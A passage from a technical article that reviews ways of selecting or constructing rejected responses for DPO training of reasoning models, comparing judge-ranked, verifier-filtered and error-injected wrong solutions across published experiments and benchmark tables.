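| Three epochs of fine-tuning | 76.7 | 18.1 | 41.9 |
| … then DPO | 81.3 | 24.6 | 47.2 |
| … then SimPO | 81.1 | 24.8 | 47.2 |
| … then REDI, α = 1 | 81.7 | 25.8 | 47.7 |
| … then REDI, α = 0.8 | 81.7 | 27.3 | 48.3 |
| Five epochs of fine-tuning | 80.4 | 21.9 | 45.8 |
| … then REDI, α = 0.8 | 83.1 | 28.1 | 49.5 |

REDI beat DPO by 1.1 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint for each method. DPO was still clearly useful. The last two rows show more clearly what the failed traces contributed. Fine-tuning had roughly stopped helping after five epochs, and REDI then added 3.7 points. The final model narrowly beat DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, which averaged 48.6 after training on 800,000 examples.

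Geng and colleagues found that DPO could do harm when both responses came from models much stronger than the student. Xu, Peng and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1, which is far stronger than their 1.5B student, and the student still improved. One difference is that they had checked the answers, so the rejected trace was usually wrong and not just somewhat worse. They compared loss functions and kept the source of the rejected traces fixed, so their results don't show whether the student would have learned more from a small model's errors.

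## Selecting rejected responses with judges, reward models and verifiers

Developers often have several wrong solutions to the same problem, whether from the student, a smaller model or a teacher. The outcome check gives them all 0, so developers need another way to choose among them. Many use a scorer, which can be a judge, a reward model or a verifier (a program or model that looks for errors in a solution).

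A scorer can rank the samples for one problem, so that the developer can reject the worst. It can catch labelling mistakes, such as a right answer marked wrong because the outcome check failed to read it. It can also measure the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair, so that the developer can keep only pairs with a large gap, or only pairs with a small one.

### Rejecting the lowest-scoring sample

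A typical procedure for ranking has four steps.

1. Sample N solutions to a problem and run the outcome check on each.
2. Drop the problem if the share of right answers falls outside a chosen range.
3. Score every remaining solution with a judge or reward model.
4. Use the highest-scoring right solution as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring wrong one as the rejected response.

In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group describe a version of this for mathematics and programming. They used problems that the model solved, for example, 20% to 60% of the time. From the N samples for each problem, they chose the response with the best reward-model score and rejected the one with the worst, a rule they call worst-of-N. They also added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.05 to the DPO loss. With eight samples, a problem in this range has three to six wrong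 solutions on average, so there are usually several for the reward model to rank.

The team then ran another round of DPO just for formatting. Each pair contained the same reasoning in two formats, and they computed the loss only on the formatting so that training did not penalise sound reasoning.

| Stage | MATH | GaoKao | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 40.8 |
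| DPO | 80.2 | 57.1 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| DPO for formatting | 80.6 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 41.2 |

The largest gains were on GaoKao, which has questions from China's university entrance exam, and more than half of that improvement came from the formatting round. The main DPO stage also included general chat data, so these scores don't show how much worst-of-N contributed. The team reports that adding more pairs for the same problems made results slightly worse, and recommends using more varied problems instead.

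A more recent example is the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026), which describes a Japanese family of models. Its developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b score them. Most of the prompts came from general fine-tuning data. The highest-scoring response was chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected. If several tied for the lowest score, the developers used up to two of them. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which would remove many pairs with an unfinished solution. They told the judge to focus on the final answer, so its scores were not meant to measure faults in the reasoning.

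Neither report compares its rule with a random choice. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) makes this comparison, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as both student and judge. Each problem was a chain of additions and subtractions with six to ten numbers of six to ten digits each. The test used only problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts but at most a quarter of the time.

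The judge compared the solutions to each problem two at a time. A solution's score was the share of its comparisons that it won:

```
score of solution i = wins of i / (n − 1)
```

When n is 8, a solution that wins two of its seven comparisons scores 0.29. One version of the dataset paired the highest-scoring correct solution with the lowest-scoring incorrect one, and the other paired a correct and an incorrect solution, each chosen at random.

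| Training | Accuracy per attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning on right solutions | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| DPO on random pairs | 29.6 | 60.5 |
| DPO on pairs picked by the judge | 34.9 | 62.0 |

Pass@1 was 5.4 points higher with the judge's pairs than with random pairs. Pass@8 was 1.5 points higher, a difference of only three of the 200 test questions. The log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing with both kinds of pair, but accuracy stopped improving halfway through training with random pairs and three quarters of the way through with the judge's pairs.

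The judge picked both responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the rejected one. But each problem had at most two right solutions and at least six wrong ones, so most of the advantage probably came from the judge's much wider choice of rejected responses. The number of wrong responses available may also explain why ranking with a reward model made so little difference for Tu and colleagues. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, was much stronger, and a model produces few wrong samples to rank on problems it usually solves.

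### Catching mislabelled responses

A scorer can also double-check the results of the outcome check and remove doubtful responses. For this purpose, it doesn't need to rank the rest.

1. Run the outcome check on every sample.
2. Give a judge the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and ask whether the solution's answer is right.
3. Keep a solution as a candidate for the chosen response only if it passes both tests, and as a candidate for the rejected response only if it fails both.
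4. If chosen responses with faulty reasoning are a concern, have the judge read their steps too and drop the flawed ones.

In the earlier example, 16% of the samples marked wrong were actually right. If the judge filters out 90% of these, but also 10% of the usable wrong solutions, the share of right samples falls to about 2%.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (September 2026) compared two ways of grading the same 997 maths responses: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, judging against the reference answers, and a strict automatic check. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses (12.7%) that the check rejected, and rejected only one that the check accepted. Some of these disagreements may be due to the check's strictness about format, but in eight of the nine cases where the response had no boxed answer, the judge was wrong. Those eight responses stopped mid-reasoning, and GPT-5.5 gave them credit for the work so far.

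A judge might similarly accept the shirt solution that ends with "Now add the tax, which". The developer would then lose a rejected response, but this does little harm because an unfinished solution teaches little about percentages. Using it as a chosen response would be worse, since DPO would train the model to stop early. Developers who have reference answers should therefore never rely on the judge alone to decide which solutions are correct.

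Without a reference answer, the filter can also remove the wrong solutions that a developer most wants to keep. A judge that has to assess the reasoning unaided is more likely to accept the answer 34, which relies on an invented tax rule, than 16.50. The rejected responses that remain after filtering are then cruder on average.

### How well judges recognise wrong mathematics

Di and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sampled answers to MATH-500 problems, paired right ones with wrong ones, and tested whether three models could identify the right answer in each pair.

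| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 48.45% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 72.67% |
| Reward model trained from Qwen3-4B | 81.37% |

The untrained 4-billion-parameter judge did no better than guessing, which would give 50%. Training it as a reward model made it better than GPT-4.1, a much larger but now old model. The reward model reached 98.89% on 14,181 pairs like those it was trained on, so developers who test a reward model only on such pairs may greatly overestimate its accuracy on other data.

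To see what such error rates would do to DPO, suppose a developer has no outcome check and lets the scorer decide which response to choose. It gets a share e of the pairs backwards. At the first step all pairs have the same weight, and a reversed pair pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction, so if the errors fall on pairs at random:

```
average first update = (1 − 2e) × update with correct labels
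```

If a scorer's errors were random, an accuracy of 81.37% would leave 63% of the average update, 72.67% would leave 45%, and 48.45% would make it slightly negative. Real errors are unlikely to be random. A scorer probably makes most of them on convincing wrong solutions, and the update for those pairs could point the wrong way even if the average update points the right way.

With an outcome check, the scorer can no longer reverse a correctly labelled pair, so its mistakes only affect which wrong solution the developer uses. Worst-of-N requires the scorer to rank wrong solutions against each other, and no figure in the table measures how well a model does this.

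Newer models have narrowed the gap between large and small judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026) found that smaller open models came within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy, which weights valid and invalid proofs equally, but were up to 25% less self-consistent. Developers can reduce random variation by averaging several grades of the same proof, but this won't remove a bias that appears in every grade.

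Such biases matter because a model trained with DPO can learn them. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* lists several that earlier research has found in judges, including a preference for their own outputs and sensitivity to response order and superficial formatting. If a judge favours long solutions, the rejected responses will tend to be shorter, and the student can widen the margins by writing more. Developers can have the judge compare each pair in both orders, tell it to ignore length, or drop pairs with very different lengths, as the LLM-jp team did.

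Hiss and colleagues show how much the choice of scorer can matter when correctness cannot separate the responses. They took 2,302 GSM8K problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved in all eight attempts, so both responses in every pair were correct and the scorer alone decided which to reject. They tried two judges and also inverse entropy, which favours solutions where the model's token predictions were more certain.

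| How they ranked the correct solutions | Rank correlation with the Qwen3-30B judge | GSM8K after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | | 67.7 |
| The student as judge | −0.20 | 69.3 |
| Inverse entropy | 0.56 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 1 | 75.5 |

The student scored 67.8% before training. Training on random pairs didn't improve its score, while training on pairs ranked by the strong judge added 7.7 points. The student's own rankings tended to go against the strong judge's, yet training on them still helped slightly, so agreement with a stronger model doesn't fully predict whether rankings will be useful. For every method, the researchers reported the best of several training configurations, which may exaggerate small gains like the one from the student's own rankings.

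They also found that training on pairs ranked by the student required a careful choice of β. On easy arithmetic problems, DPO with the common β of 0.1 cut accuracy per attempt to 5.1%, about half the model's score before training. With a β of 5, accuracy rose to 13.6%. They suggest that the student's rankings were too noisy for the lower β, which restrains the model less.

The benefit nearly disappeared with Qwen3-1.7B, the version that had already gone through instruction training. Pairs ranked by the strong judge raised its score only from 84.3% to 84.4%, and pairs of right and wrong solutions to harder problems raised it only to 85.0%. Much of what the base model learned may have been a tidier way of writing solutions, which the instruction-trained version already had.

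### Keeping pairs with a large gap

So far the scorer has chosen among responses to one problem. It can also choose among pairs from the whole dataset.

1. Score both responses in every pair, if possible several times, and average the scores.
2. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's.
3. Keep the pairs whose gap falls in the desired range, such as the 5,000 largest.

In part of its training, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* uses pairs with a mixture of score gaps between the chosen and rejected solutions. A 7-billion-parameter judge scores solutions from 0 to 1, and its scores have a correlation of 0.85 with correctness. The gap is at least 0.30 in 45% of pairs, between 0.15 and 0.30 in 30%, and smaller in the remaining 25%. The large gaps are meant to make learning robust and the small ones to teach finer distinctions. However, the paper also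 describes the sampling as favouring small gaps, which is inconsistent with these proportions.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, researchers at Capital One examined whether the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues also holds for reasoning models. The hypothesis is that a student model can learn from the difference between two weak responses. The researchers distinguished the gap in ability between the two models that write the responses from the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair.

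The student was Nvidia's Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, and the data came from 16,500 problems in OpenR1-Math. The researchers tested it on seven maths benchmarks and on science, general knowledge and programming. The DPO runs used a β of 0.2.

The first experiment compared two datasets. In one, the chosen and rejected responses were both DeepSeek-R1 traces, sorted by whether their answers were correct. The other paired chosen responses from s1-7B with rejected responses from s1-3B, both much weaker models, without checking the answers. DPO improved the student's maths by similar amounts with both datasets. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B responses alone made it worse, so the improvement depended on the contrast with the rejected responses.

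### A wider gap between the two models

Next, the researchers kept s1-3B as the source of every rejected response and took the chosen responses from increasingly strong models. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores rose steadily with the strength of those models.

To measure the gap within each pair, they had gpt-oss-120b grade every trace from one to five on five dimensions. A trace scored five on a dimension if it met all the criteria, three if it had a significant fault, and one if it failed entirely. They averaged five gradings of each trace. The last column below applies the criteria to the shirt solutions.

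| Dimension | Typical faults | Shirt solution with this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Invents data or ignores a condition | 16.50, 34 |
| Strategy coherence | Uses the wrong method or argues in a circle | 34 |
| Step coherence | Makes a leap that nothing justifies | 34 |
| Computational precision | Makes an arithmetic or sign error | 32 |
| Signal-to-noise | Digresses or repeats itself | None |

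The unfinished shirt solution could score well on all five because the prompt told the judge not to solve the problem itself and to grade only what was there in an incomplete trace. These grades therefore need to be used alongside an outcome check.

The average gap widened as the chosen model got stronger, but not indefinitely.

| Source of the chosen responses | Its score on MATH-500 | Gap in step coherence | Gap in signal-to-noise |
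|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 80.0 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 88.4 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 93.3 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B, the student itself | 91.2 | 2.01 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 92.6 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 94.2 | 2.08 | 1.34 |

The researchers attribute the better results in science and programming to these wider gaps. But the rejected responses never changed, so a wider gap always came with better chosen responses, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The gap in step coherence also barely grew once the chosen responses were as good as the student's own. Nemotron-49B scores 62.3% on GPQA, compared with 46.6% for Nemotron-8B, and some of its extra scientific knowledge could have reached the student through the chosen responses. For a developer deciding what to reject, the experiment shows little more than that a 3-billion-parameter model's responses can work.

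### Pairs with the wrong answer on top

The researchers then tested whether it matters that the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong. Nemotron-4B wrote both responses to the same 3,500 problems, and the researchers trained the student on all four combinations of right and wrong answers.

The student averaged about 71.1% on the maths benchmarks before DPO. All four combinations of right and wrong answers improved on this, even choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The usual arrangement, choosing a right answer over a wrong one, scored highest at 73.0%, while choosing one wrong answer over another scored lowest at 71.9%. The differences were even smaller in science.

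| Chosen response | Rejected response | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09 |
| Right | Right | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63 |

Both versions with an incorrect rejected response scored higher than both versions with a correct one. The researchers suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate good solutions, but a difference of half a point is too small to give this explanation much support.

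The researchers conclude from the maths results that correctness contributes to what the student learns but doesn't dominate it, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning. The results don't clearly support the second conclusion, because when the wrong solution is the chosen one, the better reasoning will usually be in the rejected solution. A preference for good reasoning should then have made the student worse, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement. Checkpoint selection may have contributed, since the researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint from shortly before the loss converged, which can produce a small gain by luck. Random variation in the sampled answers could also account for some of the 1.1 points between the best and worst combinations.

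The result also conflicts with what Hiss and colleagues found on GSM8K, where randomly ordered pairs of correct solutions left the score unchanged. It may only show that a few thousand pairs from a similar model make little difference, however they are arranged, to a student that already averages 71%. Concluding that developers can do without correct labels would be risky.

### Five thousand pairs instead of 16,500

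The last experiment started with the 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's response was chosen and s1-3B's was rejected. The researchers kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap between the judge's grades in one of the five dimensions.

Training on 1,000 pairs raised scores by up to 2 points on the easier maths benchmarks, 2.3 on the harder ones and 0.8 in science. On the harder maths benchmarks, the student averaged 56.4% before DPO and 60% after training on all 16,500 pairs. With 5,000 selected pairs, its score was within 0.65 points of the 60% average, whichever dimension was used to select them.

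Step coherence was the most consistent choice, giving the best or nearly the best result across most sizes and tests. Its advantage over strategy coherence can't mean much, because the two dimensions shared 87% of their top 1,000 pairs. Factuality and signal-to-noise shared only 28%.

The experiment shows that most of the 16,500 pairs were unnecessary. Leaving them out saves training time but not grading time, because the judge still has to grade all of them to find the best 5,000. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, which might have done nearly as well, since DPO often gets most of its benefit early in training.

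### Keeping moderately wrong solutions

*Decomposing the Delta* favours the largest gaps, whereas hard-negative mining selects rejected responses that are close to a correct solution. Researchers at NYU Shanghai took the second approach in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. They built a verifier from small models and ordinary software instead of using large judges. The verifier gives each solution six error scores and takes about 0.6 seconds per solution on a CPU.

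| Score | What raises it | How the verifier measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Steps that drift away from a reference solution | Compares numerical representations of the text |
| Structure | Missing or superfluous steps | Aligns the steps with the reference |
| Order | Steps in an implausible order | Compares the two orderings |
| Logic | A step that contradicts an earlier one or the problem | Uses a small model trained to detect contradictions |
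| Symbols | A wrong formula or, less severely, an arithmetic slip | Uses algebra software |
| Answer | A wrong final answer | Compares it with the reference answer |

The researchers combined these into two totals. "Wrongness" covers every kind of error, while "absurdity" leaves out wrong formulas, slips and wrong answers.

```
wrongness = 0.25 · answer + 0.20 · logic
            + 0.15 · ( symbols + meaning + structure ) + 0.10 · order

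absurdity = 0.35 · logic + 0.30 · structure + 0.20 · order + 0.15 · meaning
```

They chose the weights by hand and acknowledge that no theory supports them. In their example, someone buys four 3-dollar notebooks at a 10% discount and pays with a 20-dollar note. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as 10.80 dollars, but then subtracts the original price of 12 dollars from 20 and gives the change as 8 dollars instead of 9.20. It scores 1.0 for the answer, 0.41 for logic, and between 0.02 and 0.12 on the other four. The formulas give a wrongness of 0.37 and an absurdity of 0.17.

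The researchers started with about 600,000 candidate traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1, based on a public dataset from a 7-billion-parameter model. They narrowed these down in four stages.

1. Removing empty, truncated and nonsensical traces left 520,000.
2. Removing right answers with all six scores below 0.05 left 380,000.
3. Removing traces with wrongness above 0.9 and absurdity above 0.8 left 280,000.
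4. From these, they built about 10,000 pairs whose rejected response had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a raised score for structure or logic.

Here, a hard negative is "close" to a reference solution if most of its steps match but at least one breaks the argument, even if the wording differs. The shirt solution that ends in 32 has one altered product, which makes its answer wrong, but apart from that almost nothing is wrong with it. Its wrongness would be little more than 0.25, so it would probably fall below the limit, and its scores for structure and logic aren't raised either. The solution that ends in 34 has a better chance of being selected if the verifier notices that the problem contains no such tax rule.

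The researchers also wanted rejected responses in which the model was confident. But then they gave each pair a weight in the DPO loss that grows as confidence falls:

```
raw weight = wrongness + ( 1 − confidence ) + perplexity / 100

weight = 1 + 0.3 · ( raw weight / batch average − 1 )
```

Confidence is based on the probability that the model assigns to the final answer, and perplexity measures how improbable the whole solution is under the model. The selection rule thus favours wrong solutions whose final answers have high probability, while the weights emphasise wrong solutions with high perplexity.

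In practice, this contradiction has little effect. If two solutions both have a wrongness of 0.5 and a perplexity of 20, but answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second gets only about 8% more weight after the researchers' scaling. Perplexity matters more, because the values they report range from 5 to 150 and add between 0.05 and 1.5 to the raw weight. The scheme therefore mostly favours solutions to which the student assigns low probability. Cai and colleagues also found that less likely responses worked better as rejected responses, although they selected such responses rather than reweighting them.

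The researchers tested three 1.5-billion-parameter models. For comparison, they trained each one on random pairs of right and wrong solutions, with equal weights and the same number of steps. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs for random pairs and three for hard negatives.

| Starting model | MATH, before | MATH, random pairs | MATH, hard negatives | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, hard negatives |
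|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.4 | 71.9 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.3 |
| The same, fine-tuned on maths | 65.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 76.3 | 77.1 ± 0.5 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 83.4 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |

Hard negatives beat random pairs in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Each gap is several standard deviations, so chance variation between training runs can't explain it. Random pairs lowered MATH scores for all three models, although the researchers write in one passage that random pairs helped the first model. They attribute the drop to noise in labels based only on the final answer.

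It is harder to say which part of the method produced the gains, because no run used the selection without the weights or the weights without the selection. The selection probably produced most of them, since the weights stay fairly close to 1. But the selection also affected the chosen responses, which had to be well reasoned as well as correct, while the random pairs could use any correct response as the chosen one.

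The random pairs also came from the unfiltered pool, in which about one trace in eight was empty, truncated or nonsensical. Some of the advantage may therefore come from removing these traces rather than from selecting near misses over cruder mistakes. Separating these effects would have required a third dataset, with the junk removed but the wrong solutions picked at random.

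## Errors written into correct solutions

The NYU Shanghai team filtered 600,000 candidate traces to get 10,000 pairs with suitably wrong solutions. Developers can avoid most of that search by taking a correct solution and putting an error into it. They then know where the solution goes wrong and control how much text the two responses share. They also don't need the model to fail on a problem, since they can make a wrong solution from a single correct one.

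### Four methods on the shirt problem

The correct solution is "25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. 30 × 1.1 = 33." Each row below shows one way to introduce an error into it.

| Method | Correct steps kept | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the digits of one step at random | 25% of 40 is 10. | 72 − 58 = 16. |
| Have a model edit one step | 25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. | 30 × 1.1 = 32. |
| Have a model continue at a raised temperature | 25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. | The tax is 10. 30 + 10 = 40. |
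| Have a model write a whole wrong solution | None | 25% off and 10% tax make 15% off. 15% of 40 is 6. 40 − 6 = 34. |

Developers can replace digits with a short program. To edit a step, they give a model the problem, the solution so far and one correct step, and ask it to change a number, an operator or a term. To produce a wrong continuation, they cut the correct solution after some step, sample the rest at a temperature high enough to make mistakes common, and keep the continuations that fail the outcome check. To produce a whole wrong solution, they show a model the correct one and ask for a plausible but incorrect version of the same length and format.

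When the two responses share their opening steps, developers can move these into the prompt, as Step-DPO does.

Step-Controlled DPO, which Zimu Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, uses the continuation method. The developer controls the step at which errors can begin, and the model then continues naturally from its own mistake. A later comparison lists a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way at 80.1% on GSM8K and 47.7% on MATH, well below RISE, the editing method described below. But RISE's starting model scored 52.2% on MATH before the training, so the two methods almost certainly used different starting models, and the comparison provides little evidence about the methods themselves.

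### Random digits

In an early test of digit corruption, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024, *PORT*) fine-tuned the base model Falcon2-11B on the solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. They then made a preference pair from every solution step that contained a digit. The prompt was the problem and the earlier steps, the chosen response was the correct next step, and the rejected response was the same step with each digit replaced by a random one. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" became "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May".

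For comparison, the researchers had weaker models write the next step. These steps were sometimes correct, so the researchers randomised their digits too. Both kinds of rejected step therefore contained nonsensical numbers, and they differed mainly in whether the surrounding words came from the correct solution or from another model.

| Rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, base model | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
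| None, fine-tuned on correct steps | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Correct steps with random digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Gemma 2B's steps with random digits | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Llama 7B's steps with random digits | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Three random versions of each correct step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |

AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and ARC is the science question set Pang and colleagues used. The model trained with corrupted steps in its rejected responses solved about 46 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems than the fine-tuned model did. The AQuA results are much noisier because that test has only 254 problems. The paper's main reported gains of 8.47% and 18.73% are relative to the base model's scores and amount to 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points.

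The researchers tuned β, the learning rate and the number of epochs on GSM8K's test set, which probably exaggerates what DPO added to fine-tuning. But this shouldn't have favoured the correct steps over the weaker models' steps, because they tuned with Llama 7B's steps. The correct steps also did better when the training problems came from AQuA, by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on AQuA.

This fits the analysis of the DPO update, in which the contrast is concentrated on the numbers when the two responses share wording. But *PORT* is poor evidence against using smaller models' errors, which Cai and colleagues found so useful. They used complete wrong programs that kept the models' natural mistakes, whereas randomising the digits destroys natural mistakes in arithmetic.

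### Small edits to single steps

Random digits rarely resemble real errors, so RISE (error-injected self-editing) aims for errors that models do make (Xu, Yu and colleagues, *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4o find the first error in Qwen2-7B's wrong solutions to MATH problems. About three quarters of the errors were slips in otherwise reasonable steps, and most of these were miscalculations. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 46.

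From such errors they drew up five types to imitate.

| Type of error | Correct step | Edited step |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 30 × 1.1 = 33 | 30 × 1.1 = 32 |
| Wrong number or symbol substituted | 30 × 1.1 = 33 | 40 × 1.1 = 44 |
| Term left out | 30 × 1.1 = 33 | The total is 30 |
| Terms in the wrong order | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| Wrong operator | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 + 10 = 50 |

They built the dataset as follows.

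1. Sample five solutions to each problem and pair a random right one with a random wrong one. This is the full-solution pair.
2. Have the same model edit each step of the right solution, with a type of error picked at random.
3. Discard an edit if its edit distance from the original step is above a threshold. A typical edit changes about ten tokens.
4. Pick one of the remaining edited steps at random (three for Llama models) and add it to the dataset beside the full-solution pair.

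The loss adds up three parts:

```
loss = −log σ( β · margin of the edited step )
       −log σ( β · margin of the full solution )
       −λ · log π(y⁺|x)        only while π(y⁺|x) < π_ref(y⁺|x)
```

The margin for the edited step is the same as in Step-DPO, with the earlier steps included in the prompt. The last line is a likelihood term for the correct step or solution, y⁺. It applies only when y⁺ is less likely than it was before training, which can easily happen when two responses are nearly identical. The correction is small. With the paper's β of 0.4 and λ of 0.05, it raises the weight on the chosen response's gradient from 0.20 to 0.25 at a margin of 0, assuming that the term sums over tokens.

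The researchers trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and then repeated the training with one part removed at a time.

| Training | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Without edited pairs | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Without full-solution pairs | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
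| Without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | | |

Edited steps and sampled wrong solutions worked about equally well alone, and combining them scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on MATH than using either alone. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain from combining them is plausible but uncertain. Removing the likelihood term lowered scores only slightly, perhaps because an edited pair ends with the altered step, leaving little shared text after the error.

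In the last row, fine-tuning Qwen2 on the chosen solutions alone raised its MATH score from 52.2% to 59.1%, so the rejected responses can account for less than a point of RISE's 7.7-point gain. They did more to preserve the model's other abilities. On HumanEval, a programming test, fine-tuning cut the score from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, fine-tuning cut the share of correctly filled cells from 21.5% to 12.5%, while RISE raised it to 23.2%.

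Xu, Yu and colleagues also report that RISE beat Step-DPO by 4.1 points on MATH at this size. But the Step-DPO model was trained from Lai and colleagues' own fine-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, and RISE started from a different model. Among the 72-billion-parameter models, Step-DPO scored 70.8% and RISE 69.8%.

### How many edits, and of what kind

Using more edited steps per problem didn't reliably help. Qwen2's accuracy fell on both benchmarks as the number rose above one. Llama did best with three, possibly because its solutions are about three steps longer and so have more places for an error.

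Sampling more solutions per problem also lowered accuracy, even though it produced pairs for more problems. The researchers suspect that the added problems were ones the model nearly always or nearly never solves. This weakens one argument for writing errors into correct solutions, which is that it can make pairs from problems the model always solves, because those pairs may teach the model little.

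Training on a random mix of errors gave the best results, with a MATH score of 59.9%, compared with 59.0% when most edits were miscalculations, 58.6% when most were wrong substitutions and 58.7% when most were missing terms. The exact list of error types seems less important, since replacing the five prompts with a general request to "introduce an error" gave 59.7%.

RISE's advantage over ordinary DPO also shrank on a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.36% on MATH before training, 75.00% after DPO on sampled pairs, and 75.06% after RISE. On GSM8K, RISE led by half a point. This may be partly because a stronger model makes fewer of the slips RISE imitates. In the error analysis of Qwen2-7B, RISE reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, unlike DPO, but both methods increased errors in understanding problems and concepts.

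### Whole wrong traces

An edited step can only contain a local mistake. To get a solution with a misunderstanding throughout, developers can ask a model to write one. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Long Listening Thoughts* for questions about sound recordings, where the usual mistake is to mishear something.

The student model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts audio. An 80-billion-parameter text model, Qwen3-Next, generated the wrong traces. Its prompt contained the question, the correct trace and answer, a detailed written description of the recording, and instructions to write a trace of the same length and structure that reached a wrong answer by misperceiving or misinterpreting a detail.

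The main benefit of this method was that it produced more usable traces: 31,400 from 50,000 questions, compared with 4,100 from one sampling run with the student. A trace was usable if another model could continue it, identify the error and reach the right answer, and if the result passed an automatic check. A second sampling run added 4,300, but 1,800 of these were for questions that the first had already covered. Sampling produced few usable traces even though the student answers roughly a quarter of such questions wrongly, partly because it often gave an answer without any reasoning, even when the prompt asked for some.

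The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The table shows results on three audio benchmarks before and after DPO on 60,000 pairs, with a likelihood term of weight 1.

| Source of the wrong traces | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Sampled from the student | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| Written by Qwen3-Next | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

Each of these results comes from a single run, so differences of 0.3 points or less are not meaningful. Errors written into correct solutions worked as well for DPO as sampled errors, and they were much easier to collect.

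Kim, Yang and colleagues also measured how likely each kind of trace was under the student. Before fine-tuning, the written errors had an average log-probability of −2.51 per token, compared with −0.77 for the student's own. Fine-tuning on correct traces in the same format changed these averages to −1.95 and −1.62. An error from another model can therefore be closer to on-policy than it seems, if it copies a format the student has just learned. The remaining gap allows a small test of Cai and colleagues' finding that less likely responses work better as rejected responses, in which the less likely source had no clear advantage.

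The choice of loss seems to matter more for written traces. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, Singh, Su and Howard (2026) had GPT-4o write correct traces for questions that require combining two database tables, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each trace into a plausible wrong one. They trained three student models on the 1,920 pairs, using either DPO or contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term of weight 1. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

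| Student | Fine-tuned on correct traces | Then DPO | Then CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30.5 | 16.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 23.8 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 21.8 | 33.0 |

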